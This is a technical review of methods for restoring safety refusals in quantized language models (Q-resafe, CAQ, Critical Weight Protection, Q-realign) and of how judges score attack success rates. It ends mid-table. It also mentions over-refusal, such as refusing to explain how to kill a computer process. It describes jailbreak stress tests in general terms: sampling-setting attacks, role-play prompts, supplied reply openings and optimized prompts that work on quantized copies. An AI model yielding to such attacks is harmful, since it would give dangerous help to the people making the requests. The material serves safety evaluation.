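At 4 bits, the patched copies' rates are higher than the originals' by 1.5 percentage points for Llama and 0.9 for Gemma. Both differences are small, but the patched Llama's rate is six times the original's. The improvement over the unpatched copies is far too large to be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues report no confidence intervals, repeated runs with different random seeds, or labels for individual prompts, though they mention "large score variances" when describing the test materials they released. Without the individual labels, a tester has to guess how many prompts received different labels for the two models. The next table uses such guesses to calculate the simple 90% interval for paired labels, assuming one reply to each of 520 requests and rounding the number of harmful answers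 to the nearest whole number.

| Repaired 4-bit copy and original | Assumed discordant prompts | Gap (points) | 90% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, harmless data | 11 (2%) | +1.3 | 0.3 to 2.4 |
| Gemma, harmless data | 27 (5%) | +1.0 | −0.7 to 2.6 |
| Gemma, harmless data | 53 (10%) | +1.0 | −1.3 to 3.3 |
| Llama, top-p 0.95 | 105 (20%) | +1.3 | −1.9 to 4.6 |

The Llama copy in the first row would be equivalent to its original within 3 points if both models took the same test. Gemma would pass with 5% churn and fail with 10%, and either is possible. Labels change more often under random sampling, so a measured gap of 1.3 points would not rule out a true gap above 4. The protected copy may match the original in that test, but the published figures are not precise enough to confirm it.

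Inconsistent reporting adds to the doubt. For the 4-bit LLM-QAT copy of Llama with harmful data, Chen and colleagues report an ASR of 83.7% in the text but 71.2% in the table. That 12.5-point discrepancy is much larger than the gaps that are supposed to show a match. They also describe the harmless data as ten random conversations in one place and as the UltraChat 200k dataset in another.

Chen and colleagues' table omits a useful baseline, the original's ASR after fine-tuning on harmless data. In a similar experiment by Qi and colleagues, one pass through the harmless Alpaca dataset raised the 16-bit Llama's ASR from 0.3% to 16.1%. With another dataset, Dolly, it rose from 0.6% to 12.1%. Chen and colleagues' unpatched LLM-QAT and AQLM copies scored 16.9% and 18.5%, so fine-tuning alone might account for most of their loss of safety. The two studies used different data and tests, so this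 comparison is only suggestive.

Fine-tuning cannot explain all of the damage, because plain AWQ involves no fine-tuning and still has an ASR of 17.4% at 4 bits in one of the paper's tables. The cause doesn't affect whether to rely on the original's safety tests, but it matters when choosing a repair, since a different quantization method or gentler fine-tuning might avoid the damage altogether.

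It is also unclear which quantized model the patch started from. The patched 4-bit copy of Llama takes up 3.5 GB, the same as the LLM-QAT copy, which had an ASR of 16.9%. But when Chen and colleagues varied the share of weights the patch could change, the copy with no changes had an ASR of 42.2%, almost the same as the QLoRA copy. Depending on the starting model, the patch lowered the ASR by about 15 points or about 40.

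### Lower precision and other formats

Chen and colleagues also tested Llama copies at 3 and 2 bits, again with UltraChat as the calibration data.

| Bits per weight | Q-resafe | AWQ | AQLM | LLM-QAT | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.6% | 10.5% | 17.1% | 15.1% | 41.7% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 17.4% | 18.5% | 16.9% | 42.3% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 29.5% | 28.6% | 25.4% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 12.4% | 38.6% | 40.1% | 36.9% | 82.0% |

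Q-resafe has by far the lowest ASR at every precision. Even its patched 2-bit copy scores lower than any unpatched 4-bit copy. But its gap from the original's 0.3% grows from 1.5 points at 4 bits to 5.6 at 3 bits and 12.1 at 2 bits, so a claim that the 4-bit copy matches the original cannot extend to the smaller copies.

Chen and colleagues conclude that safety declines most steeply between 4 and 3 bits and more gradually after that, but this is true only of QLoRA and AWQ. For the other three methods, including Q-resafe, safety declines more between 3 and 2 bits.

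A further test covered three formats that a popular quantization library provides: LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4, a 4-bit floating-point format.

| ASR | LLM.int8() | NF4 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | 19.2% | 23.9% | 35.2% |
| After the patch | 5.2% | 5.5% | 6.0% |

Chen and colleagues call the patched models' safety comparable to that of their full-precision counterparts. They report these results without naming the model or giving its original ASR. If it was Llama, the patched copies, including the 8-bit one, are 5 to 6 points above the original's 0.3%. If it was Gemma, they are 3 to 4 points below the original's 9.2%. Either way, the patched copies are not within 3 points of the original.

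The ASRs range from 19% to 35% before the patch but are almost the same after it. This suggests that the remaining failures depend more on the patch than on the format. Training may make quite different copies behave alike, but not necessarily like the original.

### The stress tests that are missing

The plain AdvBench test includes a system prompt telling the model always to follow the user's instructions. This adds some pressure, but the original Llama still refused nearly everything, so the test was poorly suited to distinguishing mild from serious weakening. The sampling attack was better suited to this. The table shows which kinds of tests Chen and colleagues ran on each version of the patch.

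| Test | Preference-trained patch | Protected weights |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | Yes | No |
| Changed sampling settings | No | Yes |
| Role-play instructions | Only with role-play calibration data | No |
| In-the-wild jailbreak prompts | No | No |
| Supplied start of the reply | No | No |
| Other languages | No | No |
| Automatically optimized prompts | No | No |
| Multi-turn conversations | No | No |
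| Harmless requests that look alarming | No | No |

The appendix describes the work as a study of jailbreak prompts in the wild, but the datasets it lists are AdvBench, UltraChat and the role-play set. The role-play test covered only copies calibrated on role-play data, so it is not known how the copy with an ASR of 1.8% would respond to the same instructions.

Some of the missing tests cover known weaknesses of quantized models. Al Hakim and colleagues found that 4-bit AWQ raised Gemma's share of safe replies in English from 92.9% to 93.7%, but lowered it in Korean from 50.9% to 45.3%. Q-resafe's English-only tests could not have detected such a loss or shown whether the patch repairs it.

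The tests also did not cover optimized prompts, and Agnihotri and colleagues found some that work only on quantized copies. The replies to those prompts often looked compliant without containing useful harmful information, and the researchers did not search for prompts that work only on the original. Still, a patched model is also quantized, so it could have similar weaknesses of its own.

The usefulness tests don't measure over-refusal either. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval consist of ordinary questions, and the patched copies scored about as well as the originals or somewhat better. A model could score that well and still refuse to explain how to kill a computer process because the request contains the word "kill".

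The results show that preference training removes most of the excess harmful answers to plain AdvBench requests at 8 and 4 bits. They also show that protecting weights keeps harmful-answer rates close to the original's under changed sampling settings, though the paper does not report how much extra memory this takes. Testing the broader claim would require running the preference-trained 4-bit copy and the untouched original on the same requests at all six sampling settings and recording the label for each prompt.

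## Other repair methods and their comparisons with the original

Q-resafe applies preference training to a model that is already quantized. Three newer methods repair safety during quantization, so the developer needs no separate training afterward. Their targets differ, and each method's target limits what the patched model can match. Two of the methods round the activations (the signals passing between layers) as well as the weights.

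| Method | Target | Precision | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Alignment Quantization | Outputs like the original's | 4-bit weights and activations | Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-2-7B and 13B, Qwen2-7B, Mistral-7B |
| Critical Weight Protection | Safety-sensitive weights left unrounded | 60% of weights at 16 bits, the rest at 4 | Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B |
| Q-realign | Different internal signals for harmful and harmless requests | 8-bit weights and activations | Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B |

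### Copying the original's outputs

An ordinary quantizer is designed to keep the copy's outputs close to the original's, and it treats all tokens alike. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, argue that this is poorly suited to preserving the effects of safety training, which changes the probabilities of relatively few tokens. Their method, Contrastive Alignment Quantization (CAQ), uses two 16-bit reference models. It pulls the quantized model toward the original chat model and pushes it away from the pretrained model on which the chat model was built, which has had no safety training.

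For each calibration text, CAQ selects two sets of 500 tokens. The first contains the tokens that the original finds most likely, and the second contains those whose probabilities differ most between the original and the pretrained model. CAQ rescales the probabilities within each set to add up to 1, then minimizes

loss = KL(original, quantized) on the first set − α × KL(pretrained, quantized) on the second set

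The strength of the push, α, is 0.75.

In an appendix, Wee and colleagues claim that a simpler version of this loss, with α = 1 and no token sets, is lowest when the quantized model exactly equals the original. Their argument relies on KL divergence never being negative, but that doesn't limit how large the subtracted term can get. The next table shows the effect on an invented prompt with only two possible reply openings. The original refuses 90% of the time and the pretrained model 30%.

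| Quantized model refuses | Pull term | Push term | Loss at α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 90%, like the original | 0 | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| 99% | 0.14 | 2.62 | −1.82 |
| 99.9% | 0.37 | 4.22 | −2.80 |

The loss keeps falling after the quantized model reaches the original's refusal rate. Perfect training would produce a model that always refuses this prompt.

CAQ has less freedom than this example suggests because it leaves the weights alone and learns only rotations and scalings to apply before rounding. Each is paired with its inverse, so without rounding the output would be exactly the same as the original's. Training can therefore change only where the rounding errors fall, but that can still ruin a model. With α at 1, two variants that chose their tokens differently had perplexities of 69,031 and 210,176, compared with 8.43 for CAQ. Wee and colleagues attribute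 this to noise from rare tokens, but a loss with no minimum could have the same effect.

CAQ calibrates on 128 samples of encyclopedia text, so it needs no harmful requests. But the two reference models probably differ on such text mainly in style, and it is unclear how much of that difference relates to refusal.

The main safety test was SafetyBench, a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as illegal activities, mental health and privacy. It has an answer key, so it needs no judge. The unrepaired copies in the table come from OSTQuant, the quantization method that CAQ modifies.

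| SafetyBench accuracy | Pretrained | Original | OSTQuant, unrepaired | CAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.3% | 62.6% | 57.5% | 60.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 42.7% | 50.0% | 48.9% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | 61.9% | 69.4% | 66.5% | 66.8% |

CAQ recovers about half of the lost accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B, almost three quarters for Llama-2-7B and a tenth for Qwen2-7B. Wee and colleagues also compare CAQ with plain GPTQ, which scored about 36% on all three models. Beating those scores is weak evidence for CAQ, because GPTQ with 4-bit activations had badly damaged the models.

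The result for Llama-3.1-8B probably overstates the method's benefit somewhat. Wee and colleagues chose α and the number of tokens partly by this model's SafetyBench score, and scores at nearby settings varied without a clear pattern. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered accuracy from 58.6% to 58.1%, but raising it to the next setting, 0.75, increased accuracy to 60.1%. They report no repeated runs that would show how much of this variation is due to chance. On the other two models in the table, the gain over OSTQuant was only 0.8 and 0.3 points.

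For Llama-2-7B, the average safety scores of the original and the CAQ copy differ by only 0.3 points, so Wee and colleagues say that CAQ effectively recovers the original's safety. But the copy scored lower than the original in five of the seven categories, including illegal activities (43.2% against 47.1%) and ethics (43.3% against 47.9%). A 10.4-point gain in recognizing offensive content offset most of these losses in the average.

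SafetyBench also doesn't measure refusal. A model can pick the safe answer from a list and still write harmful instructions when someone asks for them. Wee and colleagues did run AdvBench on Qwen2-7B, where CAQ had the lowest attack success rate (ASR) of the quantized copies. But they show the rates only as points on a chart and don't name the judge, so the result is weak evidence of how much CAQ differs from the original.

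### Leaving sensitive weights unrounded

Critical Weight Protection, the method of Al Hakim and colleagues, keeps some of the original's weights at 16 bits. To choose them, it measures how strongly each weight affects the model's loss on two kinds of text:

safety score = average squared gradient on harmful requests − β × average squared gradient on ordinary instructions

The harmful requests are 128 examples from AdvBench, the ordinary instructions come from the Dolly dataset, and β is 1. A similar score covers fairness, using sentences with and without stereotypes. The method adds the two scores, keeps the top 60% of weights at 16 bits and quantizes the rest to 4 bits with AWQ. This averages 11.2 bits per weight, as in Q-resafe's protected copies, so an 8-billion-weight model needs about 11 GB, compared with 16 GB at full precision and 4 GB at 4 bits.

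The SNIP score in Q-resafe multiplies the gradient by the weight, so small weights tend to rank low. The squared gradient ignores the weight's size, so even a weight close to zero can be protected. But because the method subtracts the general score, a weight with averages of 25 on harmful requests and 36 on ordinary ones scores −11, while a weight with averages of 1 and 0 scores 1. The method is therefore more likely to round the first weight, even though it matters far more for safety.

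The table gives results for the original, the plain AWQ copy and the patched copy, in that order. The first two rows show ASR, where lower is safer. The last three show the share of safe replies on MultiJail, a set of 315 unsafe prompts available in several languages.

| Test | Gemma-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do-Not-Answer, ASR | 5.4 / 8.0 / 6.6% | 6.1 / 6.0 / 4.3% | 3.2 / 3.6 / 3.3% |
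| HEx-PHI, ASR | 9.3 / 8.7 / 9.3% | 9.7 / 9.0 / 7.3% | 12.7 / 14.0 / 10.0% |
| English, safe replies | 92.9 / 93.7 / 92.5% | 83.3 / 80.6 / 90.3% | 87.1 / 87.7 / 88.6% |
| Korean, safe replies | 50.9 / 45.3 / 54.5% | 15.2 / 9.6 / 66.1% | 81.3 / 80.2 / 90.1% |
| Arabic, safe replies | 57.1 / 56.0 / 62.4% | 31.9 / 24.7 / 89.1% | 81.4 / 77.6 / 89.1% |

Each test used a different method to label replies. A small trained classifier labeled the replies to Do-Not-Answer's 939 requests. For HEx-PHI, Al Hakim and colleagues generated 49 replies to each of 300 requests under different sampling settings. A scoring model picked the reply most likely to be harmful, and a second model, trained on a safety benchmark called HarmBench, labeled it. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite labeled the MultiJail replies safe, unsafe or invalid (irrelevant or nonsensical).

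All six ASRs of the patched copies are within 3 percentage points of the originals', but so are those of the unrepaired AWQ copies. The unrepaired copies were slightly closer, differing by 1.0 point on average, compared with 1.3 for the patched copies. The patched copies' differences were mostly in the safer direction, which matters to users. But these two tests can't show that the repair restored a match, because the unrepaired copies already matched the originals by this standard.

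The repair had much larger effects in Korean and Arabic. Every patched copy gave more safe replies than its original, by 4 to 57 points. Al Hakim and colleagues count this as a success, and it may be one for users, but none of the six results is equivalent to the original within 3 points.

Llama's gains also reflect more than stronger refusal. In Korean, 58% of the original's replies were invalid (irrelevant or nonsensical) and only 26% were unsafe. The share of safe replies rose by 51 points, so at least 24 of those points must have come from replies that would previously have been invalid. A tester who compared only the share of safe replies would wrongly attribute the whole gain to stronger refusal, when part of it came from better Korean.

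The patched copy consists of the original's weights, some of them rounded. Both the original and the fully rounded copy gave safe replies less than 16% of the time in Korean, so it is hard to see why rounding only some of the weights would raise the rate to 66%. Differences in prompt format or software could also have produced the jump, which Al Hakim and colleagues don't explain. The patched copy differed on ordinary instructions too, where its win rate against a fixed set of reference answers was 74.4%, compared with the original's 66.8%.

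A smaller experiment gives better evidence of a return toward the original. Quantizing Qwen2.5-7B with GPTQ raised its ASR on HEx-PHI from 12.7% to 15.0%. Protecting weights lowered it to 13.7%, though that drop is only four requests out of 300. Accuracy on SafetyBench fell from 80.4% to 78.1% with quantization and recovered to 80.7% with protection.

Al Hakim and colleagues also tested the reverse of their fairness score, which protects the weights that matter most for general ability. Fairness was then worse than with plain AWQ, which supports the idea that the choice of weights matters. They did not repeat this test for safety.

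### Comparisons with Q-resafe

Only Al Hakim and colleagues ran any part of Q-resafe, and they ran just its weight-protection variant, without preference training. The table compares that variant, which selects weights by SNIP score, with their own method on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Share of weights at 16 bits | Do-Not-Answer, critical weights | Do-Not-Answer, SNIP | HEx-PHI, critical weights | HEx-PHI, SNIP |
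|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.3% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 8.3% |
| 40% | 5.1% | 4.0% | 7.0% | 8.0% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 3.4% | 6.7% | 9.3% |

Al Hakim and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms SNIP, particularly on fairness. The safety results are mixed, since SNIP had a lower ASR on Do-Not-Answer at every share but a higher one on HEx-PHI. The differences on HEx-PHI are three to eight requests. The comparison also provides little evidence about which score repairs damage better, because plain AWQ had not made this model less safe.

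Wee and colleagues discuss Q-resafe but don't run it. They object that it needs additional curated data and gives up some of the efficiency of quantization. The data objection is weaker, because Q-resafe can take its prompts from ordinary conversations and labels each reply according to which model wrote it. The efficiency objection is fair for copies that keep many weights at 16 bits. The Q-realign paper compares its method with four other defenses against harmful fine-tuning, but not with Q-resafe. These studies therefore don't show whether repairing a model during quantization brings it closer to the original than preference training afterward does.

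### Separating harmful requests from harmless ones

*Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, in which the original, meaning the 16-bit model that is quantized, is already unsafe. This happens when a company fine-tunes a safety-trained chat model for a task, which weakens refusal, and then quantizes the result. Q-realign is designed to restore refusal during quantization using the aligned model, which is the chat model before task training.

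It works in three steps:

1. The developer runs 500 harmless and 500 harmful prompts through the aligned model and records the average activations at each layer.
2. At each layer, a simple linear classifier, called a probe, learns to tell the two groups apart. It gives each prompt a score, positive for harmful and negative for harmless. The probes were more than 90% accurate at every layer.
3. The developer quantizes the fine-tuned model layer by layer, using 150 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, and adjusts how the quantizer scales and clips the numbers.

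The third step minimizes a different loss for each kind of prompt:

harmless prompt: squared difference between the layer's output in the original and in the quantized model

harmful prompt: λ × log(1 + e^(−score))

The first loss preserves the original's behavior on harmless prompts. The second, weighted by λ, moves the activations for harmful prompts further onto the harmful side of the probe's boundary, where the aligned model tends to refuse. Before weighting, the second loss is 2.13 at a score of −2, 0.69 at 0 and 0.13 at 2. It keeps shrinking as the score rises, so it isn't minimized where the aligned model would have put the prompt. Q-realign can therefore restore the separation between harmful and harmless prompts without restoring the aligned model's replies.

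Tan and colleagues tested the models on plain AdvBench requests, used a trained classifier to judge the responses, and averaged the results over three runs. They fine-tuned each model on the Alpaca instruction data with 10% harmful examples mixed in.

| ASR | Fine-tuned original | Q-realign, 8-bit | Best other defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 44.2% | 8.7% | 15.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67.1% | 4.0% | 9.8% |
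| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.4% | 5.8% | 11.7% |

The fine-tuned originals and the other defenses apparently ran at full precision, and the table has no unrepaired 8-bit copy, so some of the drop could come from rounding alone. Rounding is unlikely to explain much of it, since 8-bit rounding barely changed refusal in Kaya's tests. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues reduced the harmful share of the calibration prompts from 75% to 50%, and the ASR for Llama-2-7B rose from 8.7% to 15.8%, which also suggests that the repair caused most of the drop.

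The lowest ASRs came from broken models. Using only harmful calibration prompts cut ASR sharply but made the replies incoherent. With 4-bit weights and activations, the ASR was 2.9%, but accuracy on the MMLU exam fell from 47.8% to 28.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Tan and colleagues call that low ASR meaningless. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, the model stayed usable but its ASR was 13.6%, so the 8-bit results don't apply to the 4-bit copies that people usually run on their own computers.

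Q-realign could also increase over-refusal. The calibration prompts are labeled, but the finished model processes every request with the same weights, so a harmless request that resembles a harmful one may fall on the harmful side of the boundary. Tan and colleagues measured task accuracy, which would not reveal this.

### When the original is itself unsafe

A faithful copy of an unsafe original is also unsafe. If a company applied CAQ to the fine-tuned Llama, its pull term would draw the copy toward a model that answers 44% of harmful requests. Critical Weight Protection would keep many of the weights that fine-tuning had damaged. Q-resafe would label the original's harmful answers as preferred. A developer could use the aligned model as the reference instead, but copying all of its outputs would tend to undo the task training along with the safety damage.

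A successfully repaired model should therefore differ from the original on harmful requests and match it on everything else. The next table shows this comparison for Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning on Alpaca with different shares of harmful examples. Tan and colleagues report an attack success rate (ASR) of zero for the aligned model, so the patched model's ASR is also the difference between the two models' ASRs.

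| Harmful share of the fine-tuning data | Original's ASR | Patched model's ASR | Gap from the original (points) | MMLU accuracy, original and patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 0.8% | −2.3 | 48.4%, 47.6% |
| 5% | 40.4% | 7.9% | −32.5 | 48.0%, 47.2% |
| 10% | 44.2% | 8.7% | −35.6 | 48.3%, 47.8% |
| 15% | 48.1% | 10.0% | −38.1 | 46.9%, 46.0% |
| 20% | 51.0% | 11.0% | −40.0 | 47.9%, 47.3% |

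The patched model passes any non-inferiority test against the fine-tuned original, but so would a very poor repair. The original answers 40.4% of harmful requests, so with a margin of 3 points, a model that answered 43% would pass if the tester measured its rate precisely enough. An equivalence test would be worse, because it would reject the patched model for being safer.

Refusal should be compared with the aligned model, and task accuracy with the fine-tuned original. Q-realign removed about four fifths of the harmful answers but did not restore the aligned model's safety. Only the copy fine-tuned without harmful examples came within 3 points of the aligned model's rate of harmful answers, and the others stayed 8 to 11 points above it. On the task, the patched models lost less than 1 point of accuracy. A claim that the patched model "matches the original" combines these two comparisons,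 and a tester should report them separately, each with its own margin.

The developer is also likely to have published a safety evaluation of the aligned model. People who fine-tune and quantize a model and then rely on that evaluation are making a claim about the aligned model, even if they never ran it. Fine-tuning on data that isn't malicious can also make a model less safe. Alpaca alone raised the ASR here from zero to 3.1%, and Qi and colleagues measured 16.1% after similar training. Before patching, a tester should therefore run the 16-bit original and the aligned model through the same stress test. If the original is worse by more than the margin, it can't serve as the safety baseline.

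The aligned model's zero rate of harmful answers applies only to plain requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 18% to 30% of requests under Chen and colleagues' sampling attack, so a tester who uses a jailbreak has to measure the aligned model again under that jailbreak. Tan and colleagues did not test any jailbreaks, and it remains unknown whether the restored separation holds when a tester uses a role-play prompt or supplies the start of the reply.

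Developers sometimes weaken refusal on purpose. For example, a company might fine-tune a model to discuss drug overdoses with doctors, which the aligned model may refuse to do. Neither 16-bit model is a suitable baseline for those requests, so the company has to write down which answers it wants before anyone can test whether the patched model gives them.

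## Whether the judge treats both models alike

An attack success rate (ASR) is calculated from a judge's labels, and every judge mislabels some replies. A comparison between the original and the patched model can be unfair even when both are scored by the same judge, because the judge may mislabel one model's replies more often than the other's.

Two rates describe these mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of harmful replies that the judge labels harmful. Specificity is the share of harmless replies, including refusals, that the judge labels harmless. Careful human readers apply a written rule to decide which replies count as harmful or harmless.

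### How judge errors change the gap

In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge derive what these errors do to a comparison between a 16-bit model and its quantized copy. The algebra is the same for an original and a patched model. If r is a model's true ASR, s the judge's sensitivity and c its specificity, then

measured ASR = s × r + (1 − c) × (1 − r)

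The first term covers the harmful replies that the judge catches, and the second covers the harmless replies that it flags by mistake.

Let the subscript o stand for the original and p for the patched model. If the judge had the original's error rates on both models, subtracting one measured ASR from the other would leave (sₒ + cₒ − 1) × (rₚ − rₒ). Two more terms account for any difference in the error rates:

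measured gap = (sₒ + cₒ − 1) × (rₚ − rₒ) + (sₚ − sₒ) × rₚ − (cₚ − cₒ) × (1 − rₚ)

When the judge has the same error rates on both models, the last two terms are zero. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 then multiplies the true gap by 0.85, so a true gap of 3.4 points would shrink to 2.9 and fall within a 3-point margin. A judge with equal error rates cannot create a gap where none exists, and it can reverse one only if it is worse than guessing.

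A judge that errs differently on the two models can do both. Suppose both models truly fail on 5% of 2,000 prompts and the judge's sensitivity is 0.90 for both, but its specificity is 0.95 for the original and 0.99 for the patched model.

| Invented case | Original | Patched model |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful replies | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful replies that the judge flags | 90 | 90 |
| Harmless replies that the judge flags | 95 | 19 |
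| Measured ASR | 9.25% | 5.45% |

The patched model appears 3.8 points safer than the original, although the two are equally safe. If the patched model's true ASR were 7%, the judge would report 7.2%, and it would appear 2 points safer than the original despite being 2 points less safe.

The judge's specificity matters most when both models refuse nearly everything. At a true ASR of 2%, a 10-point difference in the judge's sensitivity between the two models moves the measured gap by 0.2 points, while a 10-point difference in specificity moves it by 9.8. In a stress test where the patched model fails 45% of the time, the same differences move the gap by 4.5 and 5.5 points.

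### How a patch could change the judge's mistakes

A keyword list counts any reply without a listed refusal phrase as harmful, so it wrongly flags refusals that are worded differently. The original model might sometimes refuse by changing the subject or suggesting a helpline. If a patch taught the quantized model to open with "I cannot" instead, the list would wrongly flag fewer refusals and the measured ASR would fall, even if the model refused no more often than before. A patch could also have the opposite effect. Q-resafe uses the original model's replies, which should keep the wording similar unless some of those replies came from GPT.

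The judge may treat the two models differently. The nearest evidence comes from another kind of compression, which saves memory by discarding part of the key–value (KV) cache, where a model stores intermediate results for each token it reads. In *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026; not the team that developed Q-resafe) tested Qwen2.5-3B on 200 harmful requests, each preceded by about 2,000 tokens of filler text. The model answered each request once with the full cache and once with 30% of it.

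A keyword list classified 98.0% of the replies with the full cache as refusals, and 80.5% with the reduced one. The HarmBench classifier, a trained judge, classified 99.0% and 99.5% as refusals, respectively. A tester using only the keyword list would have reported a rise in attack success rate from 2.0% to 19.5%. A human annotator read 56 replies on which the two judges disagreed and agreed with the classifier on 53. Most of these replies were soft refusals, in which the model declines to help without using a stock phrase.

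The effect disappeared when the requests had no filler text or when a different method chose which parts of the cache to keep. With the full cache, the keyword list found refusals in 99.0% of the 4-bit copy's replies. Compression can therefore change how a model words its refusals, but rounding the weights to 4 bits did not noticeably do so by itself in this model.

A safety measure can also interfere with the judge directly. *When the Defense Writes the Refusal* (2026) examines keyword scoring of models that process images and text, where the defense itself may add safety language to the answers. The keyword list then matches that language, whatever else the answer contains.

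Replacing the keyword list with a language model as judge does not fully solve the problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites earlier work in which such judges gave more weight to completeness, politeness and formatting than to factual correctness or safety. A patch trained on polished conversations could change the completeness, politeness and formatting of the model's answers, and so shift the judge's scores even if the answers were no more or less safe.

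### Human labels for small quantized models

Abbas and colleagues tested for this kind of error in eight chat models with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights. They ran each model on the 520 AdvBench prompts at 16 bits, at 8 bits with LLM.int8() and at 4 bits with NF4, which produced 12,480 replies. Two people independently labeled a sample of 100 replies, 90 to AdvBench prompts and 10 to harmless ones, without knowing which model or precision each came from.

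The first keyword check searched the first 200 characters of each reply for 30 phrases. On the AdvBench part of the sample, it found only 33.3% of the refusals that people found. One model family wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe that didn't match the list, and some refusals came after a long preamble. Correcting both problems raised the share to 80.0%.

The first list did better in general than the 33.3% suggests, because Abbas and colleagues deliberately put 20 replies with these two problems into the sample. Excluding those replies, the list found 60.0% of refusals, and across all AdvBench replies it flagged 91% as many as the corrected list. But the curly apostrophe was typical of one model family, so a list with this fault could have missed nearly every refusal from one model and worked well on another.

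Abbas and colleagues then measured the change from 16 to 4 bits with several judges, including two trained safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. The last row uses the human labels to correct the automated ones.

| Judge | Change in refusals (points) | Change in harmful replies (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected keyword list | −4.7 | – |
| Llama Guard 3 | – | +3.5 |
| WildGuard | −4.2 | +3.9 |
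| Automated labels corrected with human labels | −3.6 | +2.6 |

The 4-bit copies were less safe on average under every judge, but the size of the difference depended on the judge. Refusals fell by 4.7 points when measured with the keyword list. Of those points, about 2.6 were harmful answers, 1.0 were replies that neither refused nor helped, and 1.1 were refusals that the list missed. A tester who counted every missing refusal as a successful attack would have overstated the rise in harmful answers by about 80%.

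A judge with the same error rates at both precisions could only have made each model's measured change smaller than the real one. The keyword list exaggerated the loss of refusals, which suggests that its error rates were different at 4 bits. This is not certain, because the figures are averages over eight models, and shrinking some models' changes more than others' can also distort an average.

The way a tester scores a multiple-choice test can cause the same problem. The tester can have the model choose the letter of an option, or compare the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each answer. At 4 bits, SmolLM2-1.7B's accuracy at recognizing made-up answers fell by 13.6 points when it chose letters but rose by 9.8 points under one version of the probability comparison. Quantizing to 4 bits changed how often each of the eight models picked the first option regardless of its content.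 Such a change could also affect the SafetyBench results for Contrastive Alignment Quantization.

### Replies that change with the batch

Software often processes several prompts together in a batch to save time. Abbas and colleagues found that with LLM.int8(), a model's reply to one prompt can depend on the other prompts in the batch. They ran three models on the AdvBench prompts twice, once in the original order and once in a shuffled order.

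| Model | Identical replies, 16-bit | Identical replies, 8-bit | Changed labels, 16-bit | Changed labels, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 92% | 4% | 1 | 35 |
| Gemma-3-1B | – | – | 7 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99% | 81% | – | – |

For Gemma, shuffling the prompts changed 9.6% of the 8-bit copy's labels. A tester comparing that copy with its original could mistake these changes for an effect of quantization or a patch. Qwen refused 99.8% of the prompts at 16 bits, so its labels had almost no room to change.

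The average was more stable than the individual labels. SmolLM2-1.7B refused more often at 8 bits than at 16, by 9.2 points in one order and 10.0 in the other.

The answers of a model quantized with LLM.int8() can depend on how prompts are batched because the method rounds the activations as well as the weights. Tiny numerical differences between batches, which rarely matter at 16 bits, can push an activation to a different rounded value. In a multiple-choice test, this dependence disappeared when the activations stayed at 16 bits. NF4 rounds only the weights, and rearranging the batches changed at most 0.4% of its choices. Testers of 8-bit copies can avoid the problem by running one prompt at a time, or reduce it by using the same batches for both models.

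### Q-resafe's check of its judge

Chen and colleagues, who developed Q-resafe, compared string matching with two other judges: the HarmBench classifier and GPT-4, which scored harmfulness from 1 to 5.

| Llama-2-7B-Chat | String matching | HarmBench classifier | Average harmfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.02 |
| Unpatched, 8-bit | 39.1% | 38.9% | 2.54 |
| Unpatched, 4-bit | 42.4% | 41.5% | 2.69 |

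The first two judges differ by at most 0.9 points. The harmfulness scores are also consistent with their results, since the average would be 2.70 if 42.4% of replies scored 5 and the rest scored 1. Most of the flagged replies were therefore probably harmful answers rather than unusually worded refusals. Judges with similar totals can still disagree about individual replies, and Chen and colleagues do not report such disagreements.

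The check doesn't include a patched model. This hardly affects the claim that the patch made Llama much safer, because no plausible judge error would explain a fall from about 40% to 1.8%. But the omission matters a great deal for the claim that the patched copy matches the original, which depends on a gap of 1.5 points between the original's 0.3% and the patched copy's 1.8%. Even if neither model ever gave a harmful answer, a judge with a specificity of 99.7% on the original and 98.2% on the patched copy would produce these figures.

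The true gap could also be larger than 1.5 points. If the patched copy sometimes apologized and then answered anyway, string matching would count those replies as refusals. On 520 prompts, 1.8% is about nine flagged replies. People could check those in a few minutes, but finding harmful answers that the judge missed would take much longer.

### What counts as a successful attack

Even an error-free judge has to apply some definition of success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two ASRs are comparable if they estimate meaningfully comparable quantities and each validly measures its quantity. Using one judge for both models helps with the first condition but does not ensure the second.

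*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists studies that variously define success as the absence of refusal phrases, a direct reply, harmful content or a violation of a company's policy. Its own rule is stricter than most, requiring a reply that shows an understanding of the request and answers it completely, clearly and on topic.

The definition can decide which of two models looks safer. Suppose each model gets 500 harmful requests.

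| Invented case | Original | Patched model | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete harmful answers | 20 | 5 | |
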